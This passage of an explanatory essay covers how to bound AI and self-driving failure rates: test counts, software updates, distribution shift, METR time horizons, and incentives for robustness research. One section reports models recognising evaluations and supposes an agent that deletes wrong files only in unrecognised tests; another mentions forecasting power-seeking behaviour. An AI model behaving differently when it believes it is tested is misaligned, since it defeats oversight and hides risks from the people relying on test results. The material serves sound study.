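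If the company's 3,000 tests were 30 runs of each of 100 tasks, it might have much less evidence than it thinks. If the task alone determines whether the agent deletes the wrong file, the company has effectively run 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Software updates violate the assumption that the system stays fixed. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but on many versions of the software. The school-bus fault came with a release in August 2025, so no amount of driving before then could have revealed it. Suppose a fleet covers 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks. The fleet drives 20 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, that distance can show only that the version's death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles,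 or 14 times the human rate.

Miles driven on an old version still provide some evidence if engineers can argue that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. This is harder to argue when a company replaces the whole model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the length of software tasks the model could complete about half the time rose from roughly 5 hours to 12. An agent used a million times a day would have built up about 75 million uses between the two releases. If none had failed, that would put the agent's failure rate below 1 in 25 million, but only with the old model. The new model might attempt things that the old one never got far enough to try.

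Distribution shift violates the last assumption. If an improved detector gets all 3,000 test images right on the snow team's original mix, nine-tenths clear and one-tenth snowy, the rule gives an error rate of at most 0.1% on that mix. At worst, all the detector's errors are in snow, where the rate could be 1%. Snow makes up 60% of images in the new city, so the overall error rate there could be 0.6%. That is six times the bound, the same factor as the importance weight for snow. If the test had included no snow, it would have set no limit on errors in 60% of the new city's images.

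### A constant rate of failure

METR summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the agent would complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Few customers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so it matters how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to complete 99% of them.

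The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in human time. This is what one would expect if a task were a long chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

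S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

With a 50% success horizon of 27 hours, exp(−27λ) = 0.5, so the failure rate λ is 0.693/27, or about 0.0257 per hour. The task length for 80% success is −ln 0.8/0.0257, or 8.7 hours. For 99% success, it is −ln 0.99/0.0257, or 0.39 hours (23 minutes). Each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure divides the task length by about ten, so 99.9% success would require tasks of a little over two minutes.

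METR's published figures suggest that success falls off faster than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that predicts 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord reasonably regarded as close enough. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap was wider still for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but figures in METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply only a little over one hour.

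The shape of METR's curve probably exaggerates the difference. METR fits

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success declines. This curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a model does fail a few of them, the best fit becomes flatter everywhere. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, although its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A constant rate would predict 2.9. Errors in the human times probably also push the 80% figures down.

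Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after another analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if it declines. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. The table shows how much this matters for the 27-hour agent. The value of β in the last column makes METR's curve agree with the Weibull curve at 80%.

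| Success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |

The last two columns agree at both of the success rates METR publishes, but at 99% the task length in one is twice that in the other. When Ord compared curves fitted separately to the data, their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20, and the data were not enough to tell which was right. So 23 minutes is probably too optimistic, but nobody knows by how much.

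### Why the 99% horizon is hard to measure

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one directly, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the rule of three, completing 300 independent tasks of one length without a failure would be enough to show 99% success at that length. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Even the 50% horizon was uncertain for the best models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Assuming a constant failure rate, that uncertainty alone would put its 99% horizon anywhere from about 5 to 57 minutes.

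Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, so one of METR's alternative curves caps the probability of success at 99.5%. If that cap is real, an agent will never reach 99.9%, however short the tasks are.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the 26 AIs they studied than tasks that take 2 minutes. An engineer who splits half-hour jobs into three-minute ones may therefore gain less reliability than any of the curves predicts.

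METR's tasks are also, in its words, "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based 80% horizons with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capabilities, so the ratios are rough, but a discrepancy of that size would matter more than the choice of curve.

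### Whether agents become less likely to fail

Ord took the Weibull result to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that METR's curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of each length are hard. It will complete 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. Success falls by a quarter between one hour and two but only by a sixth between two and three, so the agent seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on. But its failure rate is constant within each task, and the decline slows because nearly all its successes on the longer tasks come from the easy ones.

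Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. That points towards a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

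Zhao's analysis found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In METR's older set of tasks, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer set, nine of the ten leading models did too, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, the failure rate will appear to rise even if the agent is as dependable in its tenth hour as in its first. Testing the same task at several lengths would help settle the question.

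The constant-rate model fits METR's average success rates poorly at the 80% success level, though it might still describe failures within a single task. A company deciding which jobs to give an agent mostly needs the averages, but an engineer deciding when a person should check the agent's work would want to know whether failure is most likely near the start or the end of a task.

### Models that recognise tests

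Some language models can tell that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises early examples, including Claude 3 Opus remarking during an information retrieval test that it might be being tested. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of an alignment test.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They scored the results by AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia network. Guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit included a statement by the model that it might be in a test.

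A model can also distinguish tests from real use when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on the activations of six models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. However, test prompts are often written in a recognisable style, and a probe can detect that style even if the model makes no use of it. Changing the activations and observing what the model does gives better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed activation patterns associated with recognising tests in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common in some evaluations.

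When an agent behaves differently in tests than in use, that is a form of distribution shift, because test conditions differ from conditions of use. The test itself causes the difference, unlike an ordinary shift such as snowy weather, which happens whether or not anyone tests for it. Running more tests that the agent recognises therefore won't help.

Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and never deletes the wrong files in those, but does so in 1 in 200 of all other tasks. It would fail to recognise 150 of the company's 3,000 tests, and the chance that it deletes no wrong files in any of those 150 is 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 47%. The company would then see a perfect record and announce a bound of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate was five times as high. At a million uses a day, the agent would delete the wrong files about 5,000 times a day.

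If the company knew how often the agent recognises a test, it could correct the bound by counting only the unrecognised tests, which would give 3/150, or 2%. The unrecognised tests would have to resemble real work in other respects. The company would also need a good estimate of the recognition rate, which neither the agent's own remarks nor a probe with an AUC of 0.7 can provide. Tests built from records of real use might be harder to recognise. Monitoring the agent at work avoids the problem unless the agent also behaves differently when it knows it is being monitored.

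### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Developers can sometimes predict failures too rare to appear in their tests. Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described one way in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful one. A developer can estimate that probability even when it is tiny and no harmful answer appeared in testing, for example by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.

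Researchers can estimate the risk of rare failures by measuring how the probability of a harmful answer from the most dangerous prompts in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10 million attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in a million, and the worst of 10,000 once in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce one about once in 1,000 attempts. Extreme value theory justifies this extrapolation. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

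Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. The forecasts could predict the emergence of these behaviours in up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had used to make them. That is a substantial improvement on the rule of three, which gives the same result for 3,000 tests the model nearly failed as for 3,000 it was never close to failing.

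For an agent used a million times a day, extrapolating three orders of magnitude from 1,000 test prompts covers one day of use. A year of use is 365,000 times the size of the test, well beyond the range of those results. The method also has to sample the prompts that customers will send, so it would miss dangers that appear only when customers start to use the agent for something new. And it relies on the tail of the distribution being smooth. If a model misbehaves only after one particular phrase, or recognises the whole sample as a test, its responses to the sample might give no sign of how it would behave elsewhere.

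## Whether commercial incentives already supply the research

A pedestrian detector that could identify its own failures would save lives and help sell cars. If companies will pay for that research anyway, people who want to reduce the dangers of AI may do more good by working on something else. Andrew Critch made this argument in 2020, when he rated ten areas of AI research for their value to existential safety (preventing harm on the scale of human extinction).

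### Critch's scores

Critch called his scores "entirely subjective". Helpfulness is how much new results in an area would reduce existential risk. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about that risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress in an area falls short of what he thought necessary, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. The table gives his scores out of ten for five of the areas.

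| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is robustness to distribution shift, so it includes the snow team's problem. Critch rated it so low on helpfulness because he expected companies to use any progress mostly to release AI products sooner. He also believed that researchers in the area seldom thought hard about society, so they were unlikely to foresee what their work would lead to. The paper he valued most was Dietterich's essay on robust organisations, which had only eight citations at the time.

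Critch expected neglect of robustness research to keep falling because technology companies can't release AI products until they are robust enough to use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports his point about the incentive, describing doubts about reliability as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. But Critch also thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, and he partly credited the growth of AI safety research for the improvement since 2015. His falling neglect scores therefore partly reflect the work of safety researchers, and they don't show that companies would have done the same work on their own.

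Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, got the same score for helpfulness. Advertisers and makers of consumer products already had strong reasons to model people's preferences, and Critch thought they would remain the main users of preference learning. He extended the argument to alignment research in general, and considered its value for existential safety mostly educational. So anyone who cites Critch to dismiss snow detection in favour of alignment has to explain why his argument doesn't also apply to alignment. Companies also have plenty of reason to want an assistant that does what its users ask.

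### Earlier releases or better products

Paul Christiano questioned the first of Critch's reasons in the comments. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, research on robustness changes the release date but not the reliability of the released product. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance by releasing a product when its combined reliability and speed are high enough.

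Suppose a product has three points each for reliability and speed, and gains one point a year in both. A breakthrough then adds two points to its reliability.

| Release rule | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | Two years, reliability 5 | Immediately, reliability 5 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 10 | Two years, reliability 5 | One year, reliability 6 |

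The breakthrough brings the release forward under both rules, but users get a more reliable product only under the second. Christiano added that many developers want their systems to behave well but can't yet make them do so robustly, so better methods would help them.

Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming the first rule. He thought reliability dominated decisions about real-world technology so much that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He expected robustness research to make little direct difference to humanity's long-term future, but he did not think people should fear it for speeding up AI.

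Later evidence gives each of them some support. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer AI agents have gained much more in accuracy than in reliability. This gap is roughly what one would expect if companies released agents as soon as they were just reliable enough. The gap is harder to reconcile with Critch's view of neglect, because strong commercial pressure for reliability should have made agents more reliable.

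An earlier release can also be beneficial. Robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so research that brings them to a snowy city a year sooner could prevent injuries even if it made the cars no more reliable. Critch was worried about much more powerful systems. He thought progress in alignment would hasten their release and leave governments less time to agree on treaties about their use. His reasoning would also apply to a robustness method that worked equally well in cars and in general-purpose agents.

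Christiano's other objection concerned Critch's reason for finding the subject educational. Critch imagined society performing some operation a million times, such as handing a task over to an AI system. To be even 55% sure that none of the million ends in disaster, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. He asked how anyone could know that an operation was safe to repeat a million times when it had been safe for the first thousand in a controlled setting and that setting was changing. Christiano replied that answering this question was basically the goal of robustness research. If the answer matters so much, a score of one for helpfulness needs further justification, such as that the methods don't make real progress on the question, or that recognising a dangerous operation is much harder than predicting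 whether safe behaviour will last. Christiano noted that many people believe the opposite about the second point and expect much of the harm to come from behaviour that testers would have recognised as bad if it had appeared in training.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for an alignment newsletter, disagreed with Critch's ranking but not necessarily with his view of incentives. Shah had estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10% if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. He thought the risk was that low mainly because developers already had strong incentives to avoid such a catastrophe. Those incentives will lead companies to do much of the work, but the value of another researcher depends on what companies leave undone, and a 10% risk would still justify a great deal of extra research.

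### Harm to people who are not customers

Companies have the most reason to prevent failures that customers notice and blame on them, and much less reason to prevent rare accidents that mainly harm other people.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells an agent that helps run a power grid. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent causes a blackout that costs the public $50 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $2 million a year. If research costing $10 million a year would remove the risk, the public would gain five times what the research costs, but the company would lose at least $8 million a year by paying for it. Customers would put little pressure on the company, because there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without a blackout.

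Companies also have a reason not to publish their research, because competitors can use it. If a carmaker discovers a general way for neural networks to detect their own failures, it can share the method and lose part of its advantage, or keep it secret and leave other companies' cars dangerous.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion. It is based on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 with support from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The report argues that the AI industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money, and concludes that safety is a particularly worthwhile subject for government-funded academic research. Many of the participants were academics who would benefit from such funding. The economic reasoning doesn't depend on their motives, but it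 would be more persuasive with evidence about the size of the shortfall, and the report offers no figures on what companies spend.

Regulators can also give companies a financial reason to reduce risks to others. When California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, the company lost business over a danger to road workers, even though its cars had not hit any. A carmaker that expects similar restrictions has a commercial reason to prevent accidents involving people who aren't its customers. Financial pressure works less well as the possible harm grows. No company could compensate the victims of a disaster that cost many times its value, and no one could sue after human extinction.

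Critch's own priorities also support doing the research. He thought computer scientists could do most for existential safety by preparing for rules that the public would later demand. A company can plausibly say that a proposed rule is impossible to obey if the necessary technique is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if a working version already exists. He had fairness and interpretability in mind, but a regulator might also want to require that an AI system recognise unfamiliar conditions and hand over control. Robustness research could show whether such a rule was practical, and companies that opposed the rule would have little reason to do that research themselves.

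### What larger models and more data have fixed

Companies might solve the problem indirectly by building more capable models. Image recognition has the longest record of this. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers have made many harder versions of it.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or simulated weather, while others came from natural differences between collections of photographs. Models that performed better under the artificial changes often did little or no better under the natural ones, and most techniques intended to improve robustness did not help with natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections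 of images, which helped in several cases, although most of the loss in accuracy remained.

Much larger collections helped more. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it matched an older network's accuracy of 76%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a network similar to the older one got them wrong, CLIP scored 77% and the older network scored less than 3%. That selection means the comparison somewhat overstates CLIP's advantage. Even so, more data had solved a large part of what had looked like a separate robustness problem.

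In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks behave like this. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining its results on 12 general benchmarks, and checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. A correlation of 100% means the capability and safety rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

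| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Conversation that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Calibration error, language models | 20.1% |
| Calibration error, image models | 15.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

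About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked general capability. They recommend that safety researchers leave the problems those benchmarks measure to ordinary progress and work on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Two of them, Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create ImageNet-A, so they were applying this advice to their own work. The advice also applies to alignment, at least as MT-Bench measures it.

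A problem can remain unsolved despite a high correlation. Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on clear images and 50%, 52% and 54% in snow. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 100%, but every model still loses 40 points in snow. The snow team would need to know how quickly the snow scores would rise before it could safely wait for a better general model.

The results also separate the two demands that Amodei and colleagues made in 2016. Good performance on difficult inputs closely tracked capability. Calibration, which is part of knowing when performance is bad, did not. The choice of measure matters a great deal here. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, combines two things:

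(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

If a model always reports the same confidence, its Brier score is the squared difference between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. One that is right 98% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.0004 + 0.0196 = 0.02. The second model scores better, even though only the first model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across models, the Brier score had a correlation of more than 95% with accuracy, so a company could report a better score as progress on safety when its model had only become more accurate.

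Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in the base models they are built from. The training that turns a model into a more appealing product may therefore make its confidence less trustworthy. However, Ren and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary questions and photographs, not under distribution shift, and did not test methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence suggests that general progress neglects the second demand, but they did not directly test the case that worried Amodei and colleagues.

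### Current vision-language models

Newer models that accept both images and text have learned from far more data than the networks of 2020, but they still have surprising weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions in 133 ways and tested 11 models with downloadable weights. Most mild changes did almost no harm. On the more visual of the two sets, severe darkening reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but a mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by 8.1. Resampling or distorting the image did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 34 points.

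Larger models were not consistently more robust. The table compares two families of models on the more visual questions, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 88.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 90.2% | 60.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 86.3% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 86.6% | 57.2% |

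The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 42% of the questions correctly with no image. The worst change therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of having the image. An engineer could cause a similar failure by changing the software that resizes images before they reach the model, and might not think of that as a change in the conditions of use.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including some closed commercial ones, on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that look unusual or play little part in the scene. Performance fell notably, partly because the researchers used other models to find objects that were hard to match with their names, which was likely to make the benchmark difficult for similar models. They also didn't know what most commercial models were trained on, because developers rarely publish their training data.

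Companies have an obvious interest in stopping jailbreaks, but that work may not make their products more reliable in unusual conditions that nobody created on purpose. Jia and MaungMaung (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found that versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks could be more vulnerable than ordinary versions to difficult natural images.

Critch's forecast that robustness would hardly be neglected by 2030 could still prove right. Saxena and colleagues tested small models, and the strongest current systems may handle the same changes much better. But a car has to analyse many images a second on its onboard computer, so small models may be closer to what the snow team can use. General progress has reduced the team's problem without removing it, and average accuracy can improve while accuracy in the worst conditions falls.

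### A public programme for reliability as safety

Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about advanced AI, has paid for this kind of research. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and another philanthropic funder, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

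The programme covered systems with machine-learned parts in medicine, driving, finance and other fields, as well as general models that could support many applications. NSF listed robustness, reliability under uncertainty and safe behaviour in new conditions as kinds of safety. Its examples of silent failure included unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which is the snow detector's problem, and "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is goal misgeneralisation. A funder could therefore support work on both without deciding whether they were the same kind of failure.

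To avoid paying for ordinary product improvement, NSF excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Ren and colleagues proposed a similar test a year later. NSF's rule would probably have excluded a project to raise the general accuracy of the snow team's detector by training it on more images. A project to guarantee that a car recognises when snow has made its detector untrustworthy could have qualified, provided the researchers stated precisely what they would guarantee and in what conditions. The snow team's employer could not have applied, because only universities and non-profits were eligible. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

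In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Several of them continue the 2016 work on distribution shift almost directly:

- Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed methods for detecting data outside the normal distribution.
- A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied power systems under distributional shift, with stress tests for rare events.
- Princeton researchers set out to build a monitor that could watch a self-driving car or home robot and intervene when necessary.
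- At the University of Virginia, researchers planned to generate rare but realistic situations that make driving software fail, then improve the software.

Others were further from cars. Harvard researchers, for example, worked on mathematical assurances for generative AI in both the near and the long term.

The projects differ in how much they add to what companies already do. Waymo has a strong incentive to search for situations that confuse its cars, so the Virginia project overlaps with commercial work. A published method could still help smaller companies and regulators. A general method for detecting unfamiliar data has more possible users and is harder for any one company to profit from. The awards alone can't show whether companies would have produced the same results later.

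NSF accepted a second round of proposals in January 2024. Most of the programme's researchers had backgrounds in control theory, formal verification or physical systems with embedded software. The 2025 workshop in Pennsylvania brought them together with specialists in language models and machine-learning theory. Participants agreed on an agenda that included monitoring, better estimates of uncertainty and the certification of systems that keep learning. They also complained that much robustness research dealt with tiny artificial changes to images rather than disturbances that matter in practice, such as rain and fog.

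NSF has since archived the programme and stopped accepting proposals, but some of the research may continue because grants could last three or four years. The planned budget of $20 million had to cover every field in which a machine-learning system might do harm, and it was about a third of what MD Anderson spent on its system for advising on cancer treatment.
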